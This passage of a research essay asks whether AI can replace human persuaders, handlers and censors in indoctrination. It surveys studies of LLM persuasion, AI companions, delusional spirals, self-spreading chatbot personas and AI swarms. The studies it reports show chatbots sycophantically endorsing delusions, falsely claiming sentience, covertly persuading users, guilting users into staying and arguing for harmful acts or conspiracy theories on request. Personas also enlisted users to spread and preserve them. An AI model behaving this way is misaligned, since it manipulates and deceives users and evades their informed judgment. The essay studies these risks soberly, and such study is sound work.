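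They also estimate that the Stasi could account for up to about half of the income gap between East and West Germany. This estimate is much less certain, because it uses small differences between neighboring counties to predict what would have happened with no Stasi at all.

### Did surveillance change what people believed?

Lichter and colleagues also looked at whether people wanted the state to redistribute income, which is a rough test of socialist belief. Other research has found that East Germans supported state intervention more than West Germans did. But people from counties with more informants did not differ significantly from their neighbors. The spying seems to have made them less trusting but not more socialist. The test can't rule out a small effect, and it doesn't measure how surveillance affected the country as a whole.

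Gieseke writes that in East Germany, families, schools, universities and the official youth organization taught young people not to question party rule or the travel ban, and that the Stasi intervened only in severe cases. The Stasi's 91,000 employees are therefore a poor measure of the labor that went into indoctrination. Most of that labor came from teachers and youth leaders, whom the country would have needed in some form anyway. The Stasi's work mainly produced compliance, as people avoided strikes, hid their plans to leave and were careful about what they said.

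In September 1989, an informant code-named "Paule" told the Stasi that a group of dissidents was about to found a citizens' movement called New Forum. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi records, officers watched the founding meeting but did not intervene because they had no idea how quickly the movement would grow. The Stasi had enough staff to find out about the meeting but misjudged its importance. Within weeks, many people who had kept quiet for decades joined the protests to end the party's rule, open the border and abolish the Stasi's surveillance.

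## Can AI do the persuader's work?

A large language model is an AI system that has learned from huge amounts of text to converse, write, classify and summarize. In recent years researchers have had such models argue with tens of thousands of people and measured how much those people's opinions changed. These experiments bear on step 4 of the labor argument, which holds that AI can supply the hours of persuasion cheaply. They are cleaner evidence than most of the historical record because researchers chose at random who would talk to a persuader. But nearly all of them measure the effect of only a few minutes of conversation.

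### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each of them at random to one of two chatbots. One argues for the statement, and the other chats about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' final averages. With invented figures:

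62 (after persuasion) − 52 (control group) = 10 percentage points

An effect of 10 points is an average. Everyone may have moved 10 points, or one person in five may have moved 50 while the rest didn't move. A 10-point effect doesn't mean that 10 percent of people changed sides, because someone who goes from 20 to 30 still disagrees.

### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

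A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model.

The researchers then varied the model and its instructions to see what made it more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used to train the model | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
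| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect, open models | 2.32 |
| The same, companies' own finished models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Among the companies' finished models, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than two models that were probably much larger. It differed from the older GPT-4o only in its post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers.

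The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to estimate how much a given reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest estimate. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, making it roughly as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so an organization would not need a leading AI company's best model.

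Personal information added surprisingly little. It could include the participant's opening opinion and the reasons for it, along with facts such as age, education and party. The result suggests that the advantage of conversation over text comes mostly from something other than a profile of the listener. It doesn't show that knowing someone well is useless, because a cellmate who had heard a man's life story knew far more about him than the model had about any participant.

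The best predictor of success was the number of factual claims the model made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Two techniques that rely on rapport or shared values did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. One was "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. Recruiters for the Unification Church relied on friendship far more than on facts, but they had whole weekends to build it, and a nine-minute conversation is too short for that.

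Models that made more claims also made more false ones. The researchers' fact-checking system rated 81 percent of claims as accurate overall. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62 percent as accurate when the instructions called for facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Combining the most persuasive settings gave an effect of 15.9 points, or about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start, but about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims were probably a by-product and not what made the models persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

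Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

### AI against paid persuaders

Whether AI can replace human persuaders depends on how skilled those people are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with five groups of human persuaders. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

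| Human persuaders | Hourly pay before bonuses | Their effect, points | AI's lead over them, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. They were then coached by practicing against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who had opposed the position, 48 percent ended up supporting it after talking to the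 AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

The AI's advantage came from its speed, which let it fit much more work into the same 14 minutes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, so at equal length and pace its arguments were about as good as a champion's. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at the slower pace.

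The setting favored the AI in some ways. Canvassers usually rely on their voice and presence, but here they had to type. The experimenters also stopped people from pasting in prepared text. All the persuaders were strangers to their listeners, like the Mormon missionary at the door, so the experiment can't show how the AI would do against a friend who invites the missionaries home.

The researchers contacted the listeners again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

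### What an hour of AI conversation costs

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes, which is in the range that developers charged for their strongest models in early 2026. Suppose too that it talks at the pace of the experiment with paid persuaders, which comes to about 26 replies an hour. The listener writes 50 words each time, and the model's instructions take up 1,000 tokens. The model has to process the entire conversation again before each reply, so it reads far more than it writes:

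writing: 26 replies × 392 tokens ≈ 10,200 tokens ≈ $0.25

reading: about 177,000 tokens ≈ $0.88

total ≈ $1.13 per hour

At $1.30 to the pound, the ordinary online workers cost about 14 times as much per hour as the AI, and the canvassers about 160 times as much. Even if the AI cost ten times this estimate, it would still be cheaper than the online workers. The invented example at the start assumed 500 hours per convert, which would cost about $565 with the AI, compared with $10,000 at the $20 an hour that Beth Barnes assumed. That is about an eighteenfold saving, much less than the hundredfold saving in the example, though a cheaper model would increase it.

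But many of history's persuaders were unpaid. A party that already had two million volunteers, or a prison that used cellmates, would save little in wages by using AI. It might get more work done, though, since many Soviet agitators did no more than they had to.

The researchers in the experiment paid listeners about £12 an hour, roughly 14 times the estimated cost of the AI that talked to them.

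In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) point out that even if AI argues no better than people do, its low cost could let existing propagandists expand and allow new groups to run campaigns they could not afford before. But they also mention that AI arguments for both sides might cancel out.

### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

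Conspiracy theories looked like a harder test than policy opinions, which may be easy to change because many people hold them loosely. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked believers to describe a theory in their own words, and a version of GPT-4 then argued against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. According to Jones and Bergen, the researchers partly attributed this to the model's knowledge of obscure versions of the theories that an ordinary opponent would not know.

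Later studies have repeated the result. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which such dialogues reduced belief by 0.45 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to theories still taking shape.

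The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans and asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In one experiment, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. Participants thought the model that argued for the theory gave them more new information and better arguments than the one that argued against it. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims, the increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the reduction was still about 11.

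The new beliefs were easy to remove. After the experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Participants' belief then fell below its starting level. An indoctrinator would have to prevent such corrections, as Chinese prisons did by controlling everything a prisoner heard. A persuasive AI does not by itself control what else people hear, and people who can talk to one AI can usually talk to another.

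Participants were also more cautious in public than in private. In the last of the four experiments, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the short conversation. Three of the four models raised private belief by 16 to 23 points, but none clearly increased participants' willingness to share a post supporting the theory. Thought reform often had the opposite result, getting public statements from people who did not believe them. In the experiment, arguments against a theory changed both belief and posts.

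### From opinion to action

A movement needs people who will act for it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

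The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Facts and evidence were among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions moved mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did.

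AI also did well at raising money. In the study of paid persuaders, each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the listeners a new bonus and detected no effect of either the canvassers or the AI on what they gave.

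These results suggest that AI could get a movement's sympathizers to take small steps. A petition takes a minute to sign, and the signer can forget about it afterwards. Recruits to the early Unification Church took much larger steps, usually after weeks or months of daily contact with members.

### Persuasion outside the survey

The participants in all these experiments were paid to listen. In 2025 it emerged that researchers had also tested AI persuasion on Reddit users without telling them, by posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, note that the study raised severe ethical concerns. The users had not agreed to be research subjects, and some of the comments included invented personal histories, which readers could not weigh properly because they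 did not know that software had written them.

The test is also weak evidence about persuasion. People who post on this forum have asked for counterarguments, which makes them unusually willing listeners. They publicly credit comments that changed their view, but this doesn't show how much their view changed or whether the change lasted. At most, the test could show that AI comments can earn this credit when readers assume a person wrote them.

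Velez and colleagues ran a much better field test, which is also the longest. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After a four-week introduction, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about basic income.

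| | Change in opinion, standard deviations | Estimated change in a vote on basic income, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The one-point change in the vote is too small to distinguish from zero.

The covert chatbot had plenty of time with its users, whom the researchers paid to have at least ten conversations a week with it. But it brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of their 92,308 conversations. Four users in ten never saw it mentioned, although the researchers had chosen a subject that touches on work and money and, partway through, added economic news and conversation topics to create more openings.

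The experiment therefore tested prolonged persuasion less than its eight-week length suggests. Users had an average of 1.8 or 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income, depending on which side the chatbot argued. The sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation. That is roughly 100 to 160 words over two months, fewer than the 212 in the one open conversation. Sustained argument over the same period might have had a much larger effect.

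But sustained argument is hard to hide. Even with so few mentions, users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company or government that argued harder would probably lose more users, unless they had no alternative.

### Minutes and months

In the main experiments with paid persuaders, each conversation lasted 14 minutes. Dr. Vincent's group study in Shanghai lasted about 40,000 times as long, and the missionary work behind an average Mormon convert takes about 2,000 times as long. Extrapolating from the experiments to these cases requires knowing whether the effects of many conversations add up. They might, if each conversation brings new arguments and starts before the effect of the last has worn off. Or the first conversation may produce most of the change that argument can produce, so that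 a hundredth adds almost nothing.

There is little evidence either way. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in moral judgments persisted after 14 to 16 days, but only 47 participants remained by then. *Talk2AI* (2026) contains data on 770 Italian adults who talked with an AI in four separate rounds, which should let researchers see how trust and persuasion develop. Four rounds is still far less contact than people have when they talk every day with a friend, or with a chatbot they treat as one.

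The experiments also changed only one opinion at a time. A person can change their mind about a tax and keep the same friends, job, religion and party. Thought reform and the Unification Church demanded far larger changes, and no experiment has tested whether an AI can persuade people to make them. The participants were volunteers who could stop whenever they liked, so the results are weak evidence of how AI would affect people who want to be left alone.

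Some of these gaps will probably remain because researchers can't ethically spend months trying to turn people against their families or recruit them for a violent group. The best future evidence may come from people who have already chosen to spend months with a chatbot, though they won't have been randomly assigned to do so.

### Will models agree to do it?

Human persuaders sometimes refuse, and developers can train a model to refuse as well. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tests how often models refuse. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) gave models 600 statements to argue for, from harmless opinions about cake to endorsements of serious crimes. A second model played someone who disagreed, and a third judged whether the first had tried to persuade. No human had to read the arguments, so the researchers could include causes too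 dangerous to try on people. But the test can't show whether the arguments would have changed anyone's mind.

Many models that refused almost every direct request for help with a crime still tried to persuade someone else to commit it. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried in about 30 percent of the most clearly harmful cases.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for clearly harmful acts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90 percent of the time on one setting and about 25 percent on another that made it reason longer. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 35 percent of the time. The companies have since released newer models, and these rates can change sharply from one version to the next.

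Refusals are much rarer for milder causes. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 percent of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to undermine human control of AI. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 promoted the theory in 97 percent of conversations and GPT-5.2 in 21 percent. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, and its users ended up believing the theory less. So a company can train a model to resist such instructions, but not all companies have done so.

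Most of what Soviet agitators and Chinese propagandists said would not count as clearly harmful, so a model would be unlikely to refuse to produce it. Further training can also remove most of the safeguards against the worst requests. These safeguards restrain people who use a company's model on the company's terms, but a government that trains its own model can decide what the model refuses.

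## Can AI take the place of a personal handler or a group?

A prisoner's cellmates argued with him, but they also saw him every day, knew his weak points, corrected him, shared his danger and seemed to agree with one another. Members of the Unification Church also gave their guests affection. The short persuasion experiments tested almost none of this. Studies of AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants over weeks or longer, cover more of it, although nobody designed these products to indoctrinate anyone.

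### Daily contact

A chatbot is always available, so the amount of contact depends on how often people come back. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters, romantic partners and mentors. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 331 of those (75 percent) were still using chatbots. Among these 331, the number who described some kind of companionship rose from 173 to 217. But people who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer the second survey, so 75 percent is probably too high for the original group.

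Even a lower figure might compare well with retention in the Unification Church, which lost most of its recruits within two years. But the church asked recruits to give up their jobs and homes, while a chatbot user gives up only some time.

People usually don't spend much time talking to chatbots. In a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, 981 people agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They averaged 5.3 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged 28 (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). At that rate, the heaviest user would have needed about 56 years to match the 9,500 hours Dr. Vincent spent in group study. Participants received $100 for completing the trial, according to the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), and had no particular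 reason to talk for longer.

### Affection

The best evidence on attachment comes from a British experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered an AI model's internal calculations to produce five versions. The warmest joked, talked about its feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults to one version, to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal matters and others government policy.

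The table compares people who had the warmer versions with people who had the colder ones.

| Outcome | Effect of a warmer chatbot |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 points higher |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | 11.0 points higher |
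| Belief that AI really is conscious | 4.9 points higher |
| Emotional and social health | no detectable effect |

Liking and attachment moved in different directions. In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Yet as the month went on, people became sadder about conversations ending. At the end, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI when given the option. People were most attached to a moderately warm version, and the warmest put some people off.

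The result about consciousness matters most for indoctrination, because a relationship changed what people believed. The change appeared only after repeated conversations, and a separate group who talked to the AI once showed no detectable difference a month later. But the change was small, and most participants still thought that AI is not really conscious. The warmer versions had also talked about their feelings, which in effect gave participants evidence on the question. Nobody has shown that people adopt a companion's views on religion or politics in the same way.

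Attachment to a chatbot is also weaker than these figures may suggest. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

Religious recruiters have often had most success with lonely people, so it matters whether a chatbot can relieve loneliness. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about nine percent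 among the students who texted each other.

An earlier paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), seems to contradict this, but it measured loneliness just before and just after each chat. A conversation can cheer someone up for the evening without making them less lonely in general. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but the benefit shrank over the month and their general wellbeing did not improve.

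An indoctrinator might find an AI companion useful if it comforted people without ending their loneliness, since they would keep needing it. It would be even more useful if it drew them away from their friends, because friends outside the group often talked recruits out of joining. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users of AI companions spent less time with other people in person. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who talked to ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier and socialized less.

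But participants in both studies chose how much to use the chatbot, so having few friends may have led to heavier use. Kirk and colleagues assigned the type of chatbot at random and found no effect on loneliness or social ties. That is stronger evidence, but it covers only a few minutes of use a day for one month.

### Knowledge of weak points

At the revolutionary university, cadres let students talk freely for two weeks and later used what they had said against them. Chatbot users also reveal a lot. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues rated their comfort with sharing personal information at an average of 68 out of 100.

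The researchers also let some of the chatbots remember earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed, but memory made little difference to how much they liked the AI or how attached they became. The warm versions seemed to know people personally even without memory. In the short persuasion trials, information about the listener also added very little to the AI's persuasiveness.

A handler uses such information to find something a person is ashamed of and keep coming back to it. Neither kind of study tested this, and researchers could hardly get permission to do so. A chatbot can store the information, but nobody has measured how well it could exploit it.

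### Correction and agreement

Vincent's cellmates rejected one confession after another until he got it right, whereas consumer chatbots are much more likely to agree with their users. *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two academic groups, is the largest study of what happens when they do. It used an AI model to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. The ratings covered whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, and whether the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude.

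| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Severely vulnerable user | about 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases of handing over moral judgments or decisions were less common than severe risks to beliefs, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind.

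Some users called Claude "Master" or treated it as a guru, and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, and a few later regretted it because the words did not feel like their own. Users generally started this themselves by asking for verdicts and instructions. When their beliefs became distorted, it was usually because Claude had emphatically confirmed what they already suspected. It seldom made up a false story. Users rated these conversations higher than average.

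So some people will defer to an AI's judgment without any pressure. A movement could take advantage of that, but it would have to tell them things they did not already think. Sharma and colleagues' data can't show how many of these users would have kept obeying an AI that contradicted them.

The rates are also uncertain. They are based on the number of conversations, so one heavy user could account for many of them, and some of the apparent submission was role-play. But people who regret following the AI's advice may never return to say so, which would make the last two rates in the table too low.

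### Delusions

A few people have talked to chatbots for as long as a handler might talk to a recruit. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, many of whom came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person.

About half the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. One tried to found a church and wrote at length as its prophet. Another believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The chatbots flattered users or endorsed their ideas in more than 70 percent of messages, and often told them their discoveries were historically important. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or implied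 that it was sentient.

All 19 users expressed a bond with the chatbot. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within its next few messages. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become more affectionate.

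These logs show how a delusion can grow in conversation, but not how often it happens or whether the chatbot caused it. The 19 people, out of hundreds of millions of chatbot users, volunteered or came through a support group. The researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion and had no comparable logs from people who stayed well. Someone may start talking to a chatbot day and night because they are already becoming ill. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric records that found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful, but the review can't show how those patients would have fared without it.

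Most of the logs came from GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer models hundreds of conversation histories from 18 people who had been through such spirals and examined how the models continued them. The models still showed the same kinds of behavior. This is better evidence of how chatbots behave because the user's side of the conversation is held fixed, but it can't measure the effect on a real user.

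Indoctrination aims to give many people the same doctrine, but most of these users developed private beliefs from their own interests and fears.

### Chatbot personas with followers

In 2025 some chatbot users did arrive at similar beliefs. Adele Lopez searched by hand through hundreds of accounts, perhaps more than a thousand, mostly on Reddit, and documented the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). It began spreading rapidly in early April, mainly among GPT-4o users. People reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a distinct persona. They gave it a name, introduced it online and posted its manifestos.

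Many of the personas expressed a loose quasi-religion about spirals, recursion and consciousness, which Lopez calls Spiralism. Their users worked for them, spreading "seeds" (prompts meant to awaken a similar persona in someone else's chatbot) and saving "spores" (files for restoring a persona if it disappeared). Some founded online communities or campaigned for AI rights. A few stopped writing their own posts and only passed on what the chatbot wrote.

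Religious movements also relied on converts to recruit others, but their leaders decided the message. No organization planned Spiralism or instructed its followers. Lopez thinks it most likely spread because personas that got users to share them became more common, much as a parasite spreads without intending to. *Persona Parasitology* later tried to work out what this comparison would predict.

A reader commented on Lopez's post, objecting that the comparison leaves out what the users believed. If they sincerely thought they had found a conscious being in trouble, the reader argued, helping it was misguided kindness and needs no special explanation. Lopez replied that the chatbots had also made users feel important, as early members of a new era. Both could be true, and human movements have also drawn people in with flattery and a cause to serve.

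Lopez's search can't show how common this was, because it missed people who didn't post in public and people who tried a seed and lost interest. Lopez suspects that heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible, but had no comparison group to test this. Followers' commitment also seems to have been fragile. Many users lost faith when the chatbot told them a lie that was too obvious, and activity fell noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days.

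### A group made of software

Vincent faced eight men who agreed with one another. With AI, one operator could run thousands of accounts that appear to be different people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal *Science* published in 2026, call this a malicious AI swarm. By their definition, the accounts in a swarm:

1. keep lasting identities and memories;
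2. work toward a shared goal while varying what they say;
3. adapt to how people respond;
4. need little human supervision;
5. can operate on several platforms.

Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to create "synthetic consensus". People treat agreement among independent voices as evidence, so a thousand seemingly unconnected accounts could make an unusual opinion look normal. Swarms could also stay in a community for months and slowly change how its members talk. The paper presents these harms as possible, depending on how platforms and governments respond.

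The paper's documented examples are more limited, and neither fully meets the definition of a swarm. Deepfakes and invented news outlets appeared in several countries' 2024 election campaigns. A pro-Kremlin network copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI models would learn from them.

Schroeder and colleagues use the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 as their example of an operation run by people. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI would overcome the cost and slowness of human operators, which is a form of the labor argument. But the audience may also have been small because few people were interested, and a thousand more accounts would not necessarily have changed that.

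*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which 127 British and American participants chatted with a group of three AI agents. Some participants faced disagreement from all three agents throughout, and others from only one, at least at first. On questions of fact, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three disagreed. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Some participants noticed that the agents sounded scripted, concluded that the agents were working together, and became surer of their original view.

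Three opponents also make more arguments than one, so the number of voices may not explain the whole effect. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people conformed to a group of robots in some earlier experiments but not in others, and in one experiment children conformed while adults tended to resist. A swarm whose members passed for human might have more influence, at least until somebody exposed it.

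Replacing a real group with software would also lose some of what made group study work. In Vincent's cell, an hour of criticism affected all nine men, but if eight of them were software, it would affect only one. Denouncing a friend also pushed prisoners to justify what they had done, and that pressure would disappear for someone who found out the friend was a program.

### Does shared danger matter?

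The main objection to an AI handler is that it has nothing at stake. A cellmate could persuade a prisoner partly because he had recently been in the same position and had found a way out. A chatbot has never had to confess, can't go to prison and can't shun anyone in person. Someone who deletes a companion app loses only the companion, whereas a member who left the early Unification Church could lose a home and most of their friends.

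The experiment with first-semester students lends this some support. The students' human partners were strangers who were also starting university, and they helped more than the chatbot, which was always supportive. In Fortune (2026), the behavioral scientist Nicholas Epley says that talking to a chatbot lacks the sense of being known by another person, because "in the end, there's nothing there". But the experiment measured loneliness, not persuasion, and it can't separate the effect of a shared situation from that of talking to any human being.

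People can become attached to a chatbot anyway, as Kirk and colleagues showed. Some also come to believe that it is in danger. Many users in Moore and colleagues' logs feared that a company would erase a chatbot they believed was conscious, and they invented rituals and coded messages to preserve it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, people in the communities Lopez followed grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and a public campaign got the model back within days. The users were not in danger themselves, but believing that the chatbot was made some of them work hard on its behalf.

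A chatbot can put some pressure on people who try to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six companion apps used tactics such as guilt when users said goodbye, and these tactics kept people talking longer. A movement that controlled someone's companion could go further and threaten to take it away. Nobody has tested how much people would do to keep a companion, and many could switch to another chatbot.

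An AI could also lie about having gone through the same conversion. If told to play a former skeptic who had joined the movement and found peace, it could describe doubts much like the target's own. This would work only while the target believed the story, and a real member could also invite the target to dinner.

### AI as the recruiter's assistant

Criminals have already tried dividing this kind of work between people and AI. In a romance-baiting scam, someone befriends or courts a victim by text for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff found victims and won their trust. They asked early on about a person's job,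 family, hobbies and daily schedule, and dropped anyone who seemed poor, suspicious or slow to reply.

The researchers then tested whether AI could do the trust-building. For seven days, 22 volunteers each texted with a human and an AI, believing both were human. They trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent (about 10 people) did so for the AI, and 18 percent (about 4) did so for the human.

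This is the closest test so far of AI as a handler, but it is small. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and they recommended a different app than the AI did. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out. The volunteers thought the AI was a person, so the result shows how well AI can imitate a friend, but not whether people would do as much for something they knew was software.

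In the 34 interviews that covered AI, every insider said workers used ChatGPT daily. It translated messages, improved their style and drafted replies. None described an operation in which AI did all the trust-building, and they said trafficked workers were still cheaper. Senior staff always took over when it was time to get the money, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work.

A religious or political movement could use AI in a similar way. It could help members keep in touch with many more newcomers between meetings, while the members supplied the friendship in person and the example of someone who had joined. How much this would add depends on the work left for people. If AI did everything that the 87 percent do in the Myanmar division, and the division retrained all those workers for the remaining jobs, it could handle:

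300 people ÷ 39 in the remaining jobs ≈ 7.7 times as many victims

That assumes anyone could learn the senior jobs, which the syndicates give only to their most skilled people. Without the retraining, the division would still have only 39 people for those jobs, no matter how many victims the AI had befriended.

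## Can AI do the work of informants and censors?

Software might take over a censor's work more easily than a handler's, because nobody has to like or trust a censor. A censor has to search a large amount of material for the small part that matters to the government. Bruce Schneier expected AI to end the shortage of people who can do this. Much of the evidence on whether it has comes from China, where the government makes internet companies police their own users. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) reports that many firms employ thousands or tens of thousands of people to do this policing.

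### From a message to a visit

The work has six steps, and software does more of some than of others.

| Step | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Records messages, locations and camera images | Report what happens away from devices |
| Reading | Sorts text, pictures and video | Read languages and slang that models handle badly |
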